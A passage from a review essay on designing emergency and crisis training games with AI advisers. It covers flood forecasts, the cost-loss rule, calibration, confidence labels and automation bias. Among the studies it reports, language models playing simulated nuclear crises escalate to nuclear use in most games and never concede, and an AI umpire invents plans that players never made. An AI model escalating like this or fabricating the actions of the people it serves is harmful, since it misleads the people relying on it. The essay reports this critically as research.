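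Dai and Gottron describe the game but report no results from players. They propose experiments with altered advice and plan to give the agents human reasoning flaws, such as anchoring (staying too close to the first figure one hears). They also want to learn how AI can "steer human behavior toward optimal outcomes". That is a reasonable research question, but by that standard a good adviser is one that people follow, and trainees also need practice in rejecting advice.

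Carnegie Mellon University's *Operational Gaming Engine for Strategic Decision-Making* describes a more general platform, for subjects from company mergers to natural disasters. Each of its AI advisers represents a specialist point of view, and players brief them by chat. Bad advice may therefore result from something the player left out. That is a useful lesson for players, but organisers have to read the briefing before they can attribute the error to the adviser.

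The engine also uses a language model to assess the risk of each action a player proposes. High-risk decisions trigger a response, and players have to defend them. If the same model both advises players and assesses their actions, it will probably rate its own recommendations as safe, just as a flood model used for both the hidden river and the forecast would make the same mistakes in both. Organisers could use a different model for each job or have a person assess the risk. Carnegie Mellon's description of the engine doesn't include an evaluation of it.

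### Go-Repair and Go-Rescue

George Mason University describes two games that show players whether their decisions led to better or worse outcomes than an AI-generated solution. Go-Repair is about restoring damaged infrastructure, and Go-Rescue is about evacuating people from a hurricane. Shima Mohebbi and her students developed them for utility managers and volunteers after hearing what training Arlington County, Virginia, needed. The university reports that Go-Repair reached the final of a student app competition in 2024 but gives no evidence of what players learned.

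A computed solution is best only for the quantity that the program optimises. Suppose a utility has one repair crew and two broken power lines. Line A serves 3,000 homes and takes six hours to fix. Line B serves 300 homes and a care home, and takes four hours. The program minimises the total hours that homes spend without power:

- **A first:** (3,000 × 6) + (300 × 10) = 21,000 home-hours
- **B first:** (300 × 4) + (3,000 × 10) = 31,200 home-hours

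The program recommends starting with A, and a player who starts with B gets a 49% worse result. The player is still right to choose B, because the care home's backup power lasts five hours and some of its residents depend on ventilators. Starting with B restores the care home's power six hours sooner but adds 10,200 home-hours of outage. The program would recommend B only if the care home were weighted as more than 1,700 homes (10,200 ÷ 6).

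The program may also have too much information. If it has the storm's actual future path, a player could have found its solution only by luck. It should use the same forecast as the player.

A player who loses to the program round after round may conclude that the program is always right, and take that belief back to work. If the program's solution is also the advice that players see, it can't serve as the answer key, because the advice would always count as correct and every rejection as under-reliance. It would be better to show players what the program counted, let them change the weights, and ask them to explain why their plan differed. In the power-line example, the explanation would show that the player had thought about the care home.

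### Language models as opponents and colleagues

Language models can also play the parties trainees have to deal with, such as a mayor or a hostile government. They are cheaper than human role-players and available at any hour, but may not act as people would.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president during a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. They first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's stated accuracy and its crew's level of training between teams. Every team then learned that the president had used the weapon and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties.

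The stated accuracy had no statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended. This doesn't show that experts ignore accuracy, because an even split would put only 24 teams in each group, too few to detect a moderate effect. The misfire also happened to teams that had advised against using the weapon. This kept the second half of the experiment comparable across teams, but in training, players would learn that their decision to rely on a system makes no difference.

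GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, each writing a whole team's discussion. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices. Practising with such advisers would prepare an official poorly for a real council.

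Those models are old now, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better ones to hold better discussions. But in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) found that six newer models still mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation. They compared the models with groups of students in four training simulations, including one about an American wildfire with roles such as FEMA, the Red Cross and a power utility. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round ones. Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time.

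The drop in agreement between rounds probably overstates how far the models diverged from the students' choices. The wildfire simulation, where agreement was highest, had only one round. The students also discussed the first round's results before choosing again, while the models had to give both rounds of choices in a single reply.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crisis games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight available kinds of concession, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

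Payne had no human players to compare the models with. People rarely crossed the nuclear threshold in the Cold War games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the scenarios were too different for a direct comparison. The models' behaviour depended on the scenario. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, so an organiser who had tested it only without a deadline would have expected a cautious opponent.

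Researchers disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models learned from writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats much more than backing down. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect the design of the games. Their AI players, playing two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, avoided war when they set their own aims, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side got the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right.

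An earlier experiment also suggests that objectives matter. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) used their Snow Globe system to simulate two countries that wanted the same province. They ran each version 20 times. War broke out once when both leaders were "doves", four times when one was a "hawk" and 14 times when both were hawks. Hogan and Brennen present this as evidence that a simulated player's personality can affect the outcome, contrary to what Lamparth and colleagues found. But their "hawk" was told to pursue a national goal even if it meant starting a war, whereas the "aggressive sociopath" had only a character description. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but a designer who wants a stubborn mayor should probably give the mayor a specific goal, such as keeping the port open until Friday.

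Running each party as a separate model may also help. Snow Globe and Payne's game did this, and their players came into conflict. In the experiments by Lamparth and Solopova, one model decided for everyone, and the players were more agreeable.

An opponent played by AI can behave differently depending on the model. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the share of answers that involved threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for one model to 23% for another on the same scenarios. The benchmark used single questions rather than games, and companies have released newer models since. Organisers therefore need to test their chosen model in the scenario they plan to run.

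### Writing injects and judging moves

Panda and Reddie see more promise in using language models to help the people who run a game. Models can draft injects, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, and check the scenario for inconsistencies. Organisers can also use them to rehearse an exercise. Hogan and Brennen report that a tabletop exercise that takes a small group twenty minutes or more ran in under a minute with an AI player, so organisers could try many versions before inviting anyone.

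Somebody still has to check the draft injects against the hidden state of the hazard. An inject that reports water in the streets before the simulated river has reached the top of the levee would unintentionally mislead players. Models may also reproduce historical events that don't fit the scenario. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation in the game. A model writing injects for a hurricane near New Orleans might similarly start to follow the events of Hurricane Katrina.

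Using AI to judge moves is riskier. When Snow Globe acts as umpire, it combines the players' plans into an account of what happened next. Its most common faults are repeating itself between moves and departing from the players' stated plans, usually by making up new ones. When it makes up a plan, the player sees the consequences of an order she never gave and learns nothing about her own decision.

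### The choices in order

1. **Role.** Organisers should start with the skill they want to train. If it is using a model's advice, only the adviser has to be an AI system, and people can play the mayor and the neighbouring county. Each extra AI role adds behaviour that somebody has to test, and makes it harder to work out why a team did badly.

2. **Source of advice.** The next decision is between a live system, a script and recorded answers. With a live system, organisers should ask the exercise's main questions several times beforehand, in the language that players will use. The language can matter: Jensen and colleagues report, citing *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), that switching from English to Japanese made some models much less likely to advise a nuclear attack.

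3. **Disclosure.** Players should know that the adviser is an AI system or imitates one, that it can be wrong, and that the organisers may have written or altered its advice. They shouldn't know which advice is wrong until the debriefing. This general warning is unlikely to spoil the exercise, since the robot in the drone experiment introduced itself as fallible and people still deferred to it more often than not. Every group should get the same wording, because the survey's description of the adviser affected how often the West Point cadets changed their answers. Afterwards, organisers should explain that they chose how often a scripted adviser failed, or players may assume that the real tool fails equally often.

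4. **Logging.** For a live adviser, the log needs the exact text of every question and answer, the information the adviser had at the time, and the version of the model. Without these, nobody can establish later whether the advice was reasonable. League and Dawson warn that companies may update a model in the middle of a study. An organiser who wants to compare this year's officers with last year's needs a model that stays the same, such as one stored on the organisation's own computers.

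5. **Human umpire.** A model can draft the outcome of a move, but a person should decide it. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning or crisis response without an auditable case that it is safe to use. A training game has lower stakes, but agencies do rewrite their plans after exercises. If the model's draft has the buses leaving at noon when the team ordered them to wait, the umpire can correct it before the players see it.

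## Showing uncertain outputs and setting the decisions

If a game shows players a 30% chance of flooding instead of a recommendation, they have to judge whether the risk justifies acting. They can practise this only if they know the downsides of each choice, because a 30% chance may justify moving a few campers but not evacuating a hospital.

### The cost-loss rule

The usual way to turn a probability into a decision is to compare average costs. Suppose that protecting people costs C whether or not the flood comes, and that it avoids a loss of L if the flood does come. If the probability of flooding is p, then:

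- protecting costs C
- not protecting costs p × L on average

Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, which gives the rule:

**Protect when p > C ÷ L**

L covers only the loss that protecting would avoid. Evacuating a street doesn't keep its houses dry, so damage to the houses doesn't count.

Suppose an evacuation costs $0.6 million and would avoid a $3 million loss if the town floods. The threshold for evacuating is a 0.6 ÷ 3 = 20% chance of flooding. If the model gives a 30% chance, staying costs $0.9 million on average (30% of $3 million), so evacuating appears to save $0.3 million. A neighbouring town with the same forecast and avoidable loss might have to pay $1.2 million to evacuate. Its threshold is 40%, so its residents should stay. A single recommendation would be wrong for one of the towns, which is a good reason to show players the probability.

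### Checking a probability against its record

Now suppose that the model has often given a 30% chance of flooding before, and that floods followed only 15% of the time.

| | If the chance is 30% | If the chance is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of evacuating | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Average cost of staying | $0.9 million | $0.45 million |
| Cheaper choice | Evacuate, by $0.3 million | Stay, by $0.15 million |

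A player who evacuates based on the stated figure spends on average $0.15 million more per forecast than one who stays. Over 100 such forecasts, always evacuating would cost the town $60 million, while always staying would cost it $45 million from the 15 floods.

This player applied the rule correctly to the wrong probability. Another player might read the record correctly and then evacuate anyway because 15% sounds frightening. Instructors can tell these mistakes apart by asking players to write down the probability they believe and the threshold they are using. Correcting a miscalibrated forecast changes the decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold. If floods follow the model's 60% forecasts 45% of the time, the town should still evacuate, because 45% is also above the threshold.

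A one-page table is enough to show players how often the model gave each probability and how many floods followed. They also need to notice how long the record is. If it contains 40 forecasts of 30% and six floods, the model is probably overstating the risk, because a calibrated model would have six or fewer floods only about 2% of the time. With 20 forecasts and three floods, the share is also 15%, but a calibrated model would have three or fewer floods about 11% of the time, so a sensible player would correct the forecast less.

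The organisers have to make the game's floods match the record they hand out. If the record implies a 15% chance of flooding when the forecast says 30%, but floods follow half of those forecasts in the game, players who rightly checked the record will learn that checking it is a mistake.

A calibrated forecast can also be useless. Suppose that ten of a town's next 100 storms will cause floods. A model that gives a 10% chance before every storm is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts never reach the 20% threshold, so the town never evacuates and loses $30 million. Another model, also calibrated, gives 50% before 16 storms, eight of which cause floods, and about 2% before the other 84, two of which do. With this model, the town evacuates 16 times for $9.6 million and loses $6 million in the two floods it didn't expect, or $15.6 million in all.

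### Waiting for the next forecast

In a real emergency, decision-makers can usually put off the decision, as players can in the Hurricane Decision Simulator. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a 30% chance of flooding and will update its forecast in six hours. There is a 40% chance that the new forecast will be 60% and a 60% chance that it will be 10%. The possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%), because if players could expect the figure to rise, it should already be higher.

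Waiting makes an evacuation less effective. Suppose a late evacuation still costs $0.6 million, but some people get stuck in traffic, so $0.6 million of the avoidable loss remains if the flood comes.

- **If the new figure is 60%**, the town evacuates late, at an average cost of 0.6 + (60% × 0.6) = $0.96 million.
- **If the new figure is 10%**, the town stays, at an average cost of 10% × 3 = $0.3 million.
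- **Waiting therefore costs** (0.4 × 0.96) + (0.6 × 0.3) = $0.564 million on average.

Evacuating at once costs $0.6 million, so waiting is slightly better, even though 30% is well above the threshold. Evacuating now becomes the better choice if a late evacuation would fail to prevent more than $0.75 million of the loss. Players therefore need to know how much harm a six-hour delay would do and how much the next forecast is likely to change. If the forecast will almost certainly stay near 30%, they gain nothing by waiting.

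### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares sums of money, but people can reasonably disagree about how to price much of what matters in an evacuation. If the agency counts the deaths that evacuating would prevent as a further loss of $9 million, L rises to $12 million and the threshold falls from 20% to 5%. Evacuations can also cause deaths, and counting those raises C.

The rule also doesn't account for who bears the cost. In an evacuation, the agency may lose some buses, while hourly workers may lose a week's wages. Two plans with the same average cost can burden very different people, and choosing the fairer one doesn't mean a player has misread the forecast.

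False alarms may make people reluctant to act on later warnings. *Willingness-to-pay for a probabilistic flood forecast* (Arnal, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) cites work by LeClerc and Joslyn on this "cry wolf" effect. Organisers can include it by charging K for each false alarm, which changes the threshold to (C + K) ÷ (L + K). With K at $0.3 million, the threshold in the example rises from 20% to 27%. However, nobody knows the true value of K. A game can show the effect by having fewer residents leave after each false alarm, but the designer will have to guess how many fewer.

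Finally, averages are a poor guide for a town that couldn't recover from a single $3 million loss. It may prefer to pay for evacuations that usually prove unnecessary.

In training, each team could agree on its threshold before play and give its reasons. The organisers can then check whether the team's decisions were consistent with that threshold, and discuss the threshold itself separately.

### Flood games with hydrologists

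Several games have tested whether people decide better when they can see the uncertainty. Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger (2013), in *Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?*, ran a 15-minute game at a 2012 conference and collected complete answers from 98 people, mostly hydrologists and forecasters. Players managed a gate that could divert a river onto farmland to save a town. Opening it cost 2,000 tokens in compensation to farmers, and a flood in the town cost 7,000, so opening the gate was worthwhile when the probability of a flood exceeded 2,000 ÷ 7,000 = 29%.

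The town flooded if the river rose above 3.9 metres. In the first six rounds, players saw the forecast peak, an error band and the probability of flooding. They then played the same six cases in a different order, with only the forecast peak in the first four rounds and an error band added in the last two.

| Forecast peak | Chance of flooding | Cost-loss rule | Opened, with probability | Opened, without it | Flood? |
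|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.81 ± 0.07 m | 10% | Keep shut | 6% | 83% | No |
| 3.89 ± 0.25 m | 48% | Open | 79% | 86% (band shown) | No |
| 3.71 ± 0.16 m | 13% | Keep shut | 7% | 62% | No |
| 3.52 ± 0.51 m | 24% | Keep shut | 44% | 10% | No |
| 3.58 ± 0.37 m | 20% | Keep shut | 24% | 12% | Yes |
| 3.94 ± 0.61 m | 53% | Open | 95% | 91% (band shown) | Yes |

When players weren't shown the probability, they opened the gate more often the closer the forecast was to 3.9 metres. That is understandable, but distance alone is misleading. The first forecast is close to the flood level but very precise, so a flood is unlikely. The fourth is much lower but so uncertain that a flood is more than twice as likely as with the first.

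Ramos and colleagues judged decisions by whether a flood occurred. By that measure, the majority of players chose correctly in four of the six cases when they were shown the probability and in two when they were not. This counts keeping the gate shut at a 20% probability as a mistake because the town flooded, even though it was the right decision. By the cost-loss rule, the majority was right in all six cases with the probability and in four without it. Individual decisions followed the rule 82% of the time with the probability and 68% without it.

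Players finished the second game with about 3,000 fewer tokens on average than the first, and 72 of the 98 did worse. Part of the drop was bad luck. If we score each decision using the stated probability of flooding rather than what happened, the average difference is about 1,400 tokens.

The order of play may explain some of the rest. The second game opened with a flood, and 86 of the 98 players had left the gate shut. In the next round, the 3.81-metre case, 72 of those 86 opened it. The jump from 6% to 83% therefore probably reflects both the missing probability and the 7,000 tokens players had just lost. The Flood Forecasting Service's *Uncertainty in flooding predictions* (2013) reports a similar game with 80 hydrologists, who also acted more appropriately and lost less money when they had probabilities. But they also played the version with uncertainty first, so the result has the same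 weakness. To separate the two explanations, organisers would need to have half the players play the versions in reverse order.

Hydrologists are also unusually comfortable with probabilities, but the benefit may not be limited to specialists. Ramos and colleagues cite laboratory work by Roulston and Kaplan in which information about uncertainty improved people's decisions regardless of their academic background.

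In the game by Arnal and colleagues, protection cost 2,000 tokens and an unprotected flood cost 4,000, so the threshold for buying protection was 50%. This made the game much easier, because the chance of flooding passes 50% exactly when the middle of the forecast range passes the flood level. Players could follow the middle figure and ignore the rest. Organisers who want people to practise using the whole forecast should choose costs that put the threshold well away from 50%.

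Two-thirds of the game's 129 players received forecasts that were consistently too high or too low, and nobody told them. Some seem to have noticed, because they stopped following the middle figure when it would have misled them. Players tended to judge forecasts more harshly for missing floods than for giving false alarms. Arnal and colleagues suggest that this was because a flood cost twice as much as protection, but money alone doesn't explain the difference, since both mistakes wasted 2,000 tokens. A player who missed a flood paid 4,000 tokens instead of 2,000, and one who protected needlessly paid 2,000 instead of nothing.

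Before the second round, players bid for a new set of forecasts, and only the highest 30% of bidders were to get one. Those who bought the forecasts spent 1.2 times the lowest possible amount on floods and protection, while those without them spent 3.1 times that amount. This shows that a good forecast is better than none, but not that showing uncertainty helps, because no player was given a forecast as a single figure. The buyers also paid about 1,000 tokens more for the forecasts than they saved by using them, and none of the six winners had bought any.

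### ANYCaRE

These games reduce a flood to one decision, made by one person, with fixed prices. The role-playing game in *ANYCaRE* (Terti, Ruin and colleagues, 2019) is closer to the work of an emergency operations centre. Ten to twelve people sit around a table for up to two hours and decide together how to protect an imaginary city.

In the flood version, a festival will bring up to 10,000 people to the riverside near the city's main bridge on Saturday. Players represent the weather and river forecasters, the first responders, the municipality and the road services, and each role receives its own information. Cancelling the festival would be expensive and unpopular. If the players let it go ahead and debris blocks the bridge, thousands of people will be in the path of the flood.

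The game has three rounds, and in the flood version each round covers one day. Every round has two halves of eight to ten minutes each. In the first half, players get ordinary rainfall and river forecasts. In the second, they also get more detailed forecasts, estimates of the people and property a flood would affect, and invented social media posts. In both halves, the group chooses whether to monitor the situation, take precautions or activate the emergency plan. It then picks specific measures from a worksheet and rates its confidence.

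Terti and colleagues report on four sessions with 46 players, including researchers, forecasters, emergency managers and students. In most cases, players were more confident after the second half of a round, but the groups often chose much the same measures in both halves. In some sessions, the more detailed forecasts didn't lead to better decisions. At a session in Mikkeli, Finland, which used a windstorm instead of a flood, professional forecasters spotted the danger in the first round from the basic information.

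The social media posts produced the clearest changes in decisions. Ten students in Grenoble, who knew little about river forecasts, changed their decisions greatly after seeing the second half's information. In the last round of all three flood sessions, a picture showed the bridge blocked with wood and debris, and groups that had planned no action there put up flood protection and closed the road. Such a picture is strong evidence if it is genuine, but Terti and colleagues note that emergency communication experts worry about the reliability of social media posts.

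A group that becomes more confident hasn't necessarily judged the situation better. The extra confidence may help it act quickly on a right decision, but also makes it less likely to reconsider a wrong one. The extra information always came after the group had spent about ten minutes on the problem, and people may become surer of a decision just by discussing it for longer. A control group that got another ten minutes but no new information would show how much of the increase in confidence came from the forecasts.

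Organisers could check whether groups that say they are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time, as is done with forecasts. ANYCaRE's first four sessions produced only 24 group decisions, too few for this test, which would also need an agreed right answer for each decision. The designers left penalties optional because they cared more about discussion, though players asked for penalty scores or limited resources in three written comments.

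Terti, Ruin and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving decision-making during high-impact hydrometeorological events* that more than 300 people have played the game since 2017. The main reported benefit is still increased confidence. In debriefings, players also said they struggled with too much data and with deciding what to do first. The developers are now working on a successor, PICSCaRE, that adds a computer simulation of how residents respond. Players could then see whether a warning moved any of the simulated residents out of danger.

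### Figures, ranges and maps

The same forecast can look safe or alarming depending on what the screen shows. For example, the forecast peak for the town behind a 5.2-metre levee is 4.9 metres, with a typical error of 0.6 metres.

| Display | What players see | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | Peak 4.9 m | It is below the levee, so the town looks safe |
| Range | Peak 4.3–5.5 m, with about two chances in three | Players may think that nothing outside the range can happen |
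| Probability | 31% chance of flooding | It doesn't show how deep the water would be |
| Map | Streets that the forecast peak would flood | The edge of the coloured area looks like the edge of the danger |
| Confidence score | "Evacuate: medium confidence" | The score may not match the model's record |
| Explanation | "Upstream gauges are rising fast" | Wrong advice can come with a plausible reason |

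Players can see from a range that the water could pass the top of the levee, but they still have to estimate how likely that is before they can apply the cost-loss rule. If they are given the probability, they can apply the rule directly. The game by Ramos and colleagues showed players the range and the probability together, so we can't tell from its results which of the two helped.

The map may be the worst of these displays, because people believe maps easily. A map of the 4.9-metre peak would show no flooding behind the levee, despite the 31% chance. Colouring each street by its chance of flooding avoids this, but players then have to read dozens of probabilities at once. Adding a second map of a 5.5-metre peak is simpler and shows players the flood they would be protecting against.

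ANYCaRE offers some evidence that these displays are hard to use under pressure. One player said that non-experts find probabilistic information difficult to understand, and players asked for better explanations of the weather and river data in seven written comments. In the first two sessions, the groups talked more about the river and weather forecasts than about the damage estimates. Terti and colleagues suggest that players may have been unfamiliar with these estimates, distrusted them or found the graphics unhelpful. They didn't test these explanations separately, and none of these games compared a map with a number for the same decision. For now, a sensible approach is to show the probability beside the map and give players a practice round with both.

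### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the estimated probability that the model's answer is right, which isn't the same as the probability of disaster. If a model predicts with 75% confidence that a town won't flood, the estimated chance of a flood is 25%. If the threshold for evacuation is a 20% chance of flooding, the town should evacuate, even though it probably won't flood. Players need to practise this conversion because the word "confident" makes it easy to forget.

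Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how people respond to such scores. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a scripted AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence was what the researchers called well calibrated, but by only 2 points when it was miscalibrated.

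The result doesn't mean that calibrating a real model would add 18 points. Fregosi and colleagues called a label calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. Applying this definition requires knowing the answer to each puzzle. Forecasts of 70% that are perfectly calibrated in the usual sense are still wrong three times in ten, and this definition would call those three cases miscalibrated if the label was "high". The experiment compares puzzles where the label matched whether the AI was right with puzzles where it didn't. The puzzles also differed and came in a fixed order, so their difficulty could have affected the comparison.

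The study does show how strongly people follow a confidence label. Participants were more likely to drop a right answer for a wrong one when the AI's stated confidence was high, and more likely to reject right advice when it was low. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the stated confidence was inaccurate. A simpler reading is that they followed advice labelled as high confidence and ignored advice labelled as low confidence, which helped when the label was accurate.

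*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition closer to the forecaster's. In the first experiment, 126 people had to identify cities from photographs with the help of an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its stated confidence averaged 70% for a third of the participants and either 60% or 80% for the others.

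| AI's average confidence | Gain in accuracy from the advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points | 28% | 73% |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points | 41% | – |
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points | – | 83% |

Poor calibration lowered performance by about 5 points here, which is probably a better guide to what organisers can expect than the 18-point gap in the puzzle experiment. Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised the poor calibration.

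In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on each practice answer. About three-quarters now recognised a miscalibrated AI. Those with the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, and their overall results didn't improve significantly.

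The flood example suggests showing players how often floods followed the model's past forecasts. A player who is told only that the model overstates the risk has to guess whether 30% means 25% or 5%. A record showing that floods follow 15% of the model's 30% forecasts gives her a number to compare with the threshold. Li and colleagues didn't test whether people use such a record well, but a game could easily test this by giving some teams the warning and others the record.

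### When players have information of their own

Even a perfectly calibrated score can be hard to combine with what a player already knows. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, studied this in a card game with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess.

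The AI's probabilities were calibrated for the three main groups, but the researchers manipulated which cards players saw. In one group, players tended to see too many black cards when the pile had more red than the AI's figure implied, and too many red cards when it had less. For any given AI figure, players who felt surer of red were therefore more likely to be wrong. After a poor first guess, players in this group went on to make the best guess less often than players in the other two groups, by at least 15 percentage points.

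Something similar could happen in an operations room. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of flooding on days when heavy rain has fallen somewhere in the river basin. If the rain fell far upstream, the river nearby is still low, but the chance of a flood is above 40%. An officer who lowers the estimate because the river is low moves it in the wrong direction. The model is calibrated over all such days, so she couldn't discover her mistake from its record alone.

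Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also adjusted the AI's figures using data on how confident earlier players had been, which improved results by only about 2 percentage points. In training, it may work better to tell players which information the model already includes, so that they don't count the river gauge twice or use it to overrule an AI figure based on rain they can't see. This is a guess, since the card game didn't test it.

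### Explanations

An explanation gives players something to check. If a model recommends evacuating because the upstream gauges are rising fast, players can look at the gauges. But explanations can persuade people to accept bad advice, and Fregosi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations made wrong answers look reliable.

Designers also have to decide whether explanations should appear automatically or when players ask for them. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) compared these options in a pilot with 263 people without medical training. Participants read about casualties and chose whom to treat first. They then rated their trust in a simulated decision-maker that had made either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. Some saw its explanation by default, some could open it with a button,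 and the rest got none.

Showing the explanation by default made no detectable difference to trust compared with putting it behind a button (p = 0.82). Trust was somewhat lower with no explanation, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.10). Agreement mattered more, as the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant.

The researchers' figures don't support their conclusion that explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI. The tests for such a difference were far from significant, and the estimates point the other way. Removing the explanation multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 among people who disagreed with the AI and by about 0.90 among those who agreed.

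The pilot measured trust, and its cases had no right answers, so it can't show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. An exercise can test this by explaining some right and some wrong recommendations in a way players can check. Until there are better results, putting the explanation behind a button has one practical advantage for training, which is that the log records who pressed it before deciding. If the explanation is always on the screen, there is no record of whether anyone read it.

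## Including model errors and time pressure

If a model in a game is always right, players who check its output never find an error, so they gradually stop checking. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes this as a loop in which correct advice raises trust, trust reduces checking, and the lack of bad consequences reinforces the habit of not checking. Practising with a flawless model can therefore make officers worse at using a real one. Designers can break the loop by having the model make errors during training, and can add time pressure once players know how to check its output.

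### Failures in a simulated spacecraft

Much of the evidence comes from several experiments in which researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system normally keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits by itself. When a part fails, an automated aid sounds an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading for ten seconds. The log therefore records which readings each person opened.

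Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people on this kind of task. Some were only told that the aid might fail, while others also encountered false diagnoses during training. The second group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed the aid when it gave a false diagnosis in the test. That is only five people, so the experiment is better evidence about how training affects checking than about how it affects errors.

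The improvement was also narrow. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports that in an early test of this training, people who had been given false diagnoses didn't check the readings any more often when the aid gave no diagnosis. They had learned to doubt its diagnoses but not to look for faults it might have missed.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tested the opposite error, in which the aid misses a fault, with 23 engineering students. They warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. In the test, 8 of the 10 students who had only been warned (80%) overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 2 of the 11 who had met such misses in training (18%). The groups were tiny, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

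At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned from one real failure what it hadn't learned from the warning. Training can't prevent the surprise of a first failure, but it can make sure that people experience it in an exercise.

Experience with missed faults did not protect students from following a false diagnosis. At the end of the test, 74% of the students followed one, with almost no difference between the groups. On earlier faults, the students who caught the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings, while those who followed it had checked only 49%.

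Sauer and colleagues (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar task, each with an aid that was fully reliable, misdiagnosed faults or missed them. A week later, everyone worked for three hours and encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to follow a false diagnosis. They may have learned that the aid's only weakness was missing faults, and so believed it whenever it raised an alarm. False diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults did.

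An organiser who wants officers to catch both false and missing flood warnings has to include both in the exercise. This is inconvenient, but it also means people can learn to doubt one function of a model without rejecting the rest.

### One early error

The largest of these experiments tested whether a single error is enough. Manzey and colleagues had 88 engineering students work with an aid that gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row and then a false one. Half the students had also received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey explain in *Misuse of automation* that the researchers had told all the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should always cross-check it.

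| Followed the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier error | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One early error | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The totals suggest that one early error cut the mistakes by about three-quarters, but almost all of the difference comes from the students who worked with the aid for a short time. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups with and without the early error differed by only one person. These numbers are too small to show whether the protection lasts.

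The data on checking are more encouraging. Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had encountered the early error opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and the gap lasted the whole session.

People can open a reading without taking it in. Of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had seen, and three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In an earlier experiment in the same article, 11 of the 18 people who followed a false diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings.

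Organisers can't use a game's log to distinguish such a player from one who checked properly. They could ask players to type in the gauge reading before accepting the forecast. This takes a few seconds, and a player who types "4.1 m and rising" has at least read the number.

### Repeating the idea with AI advisers

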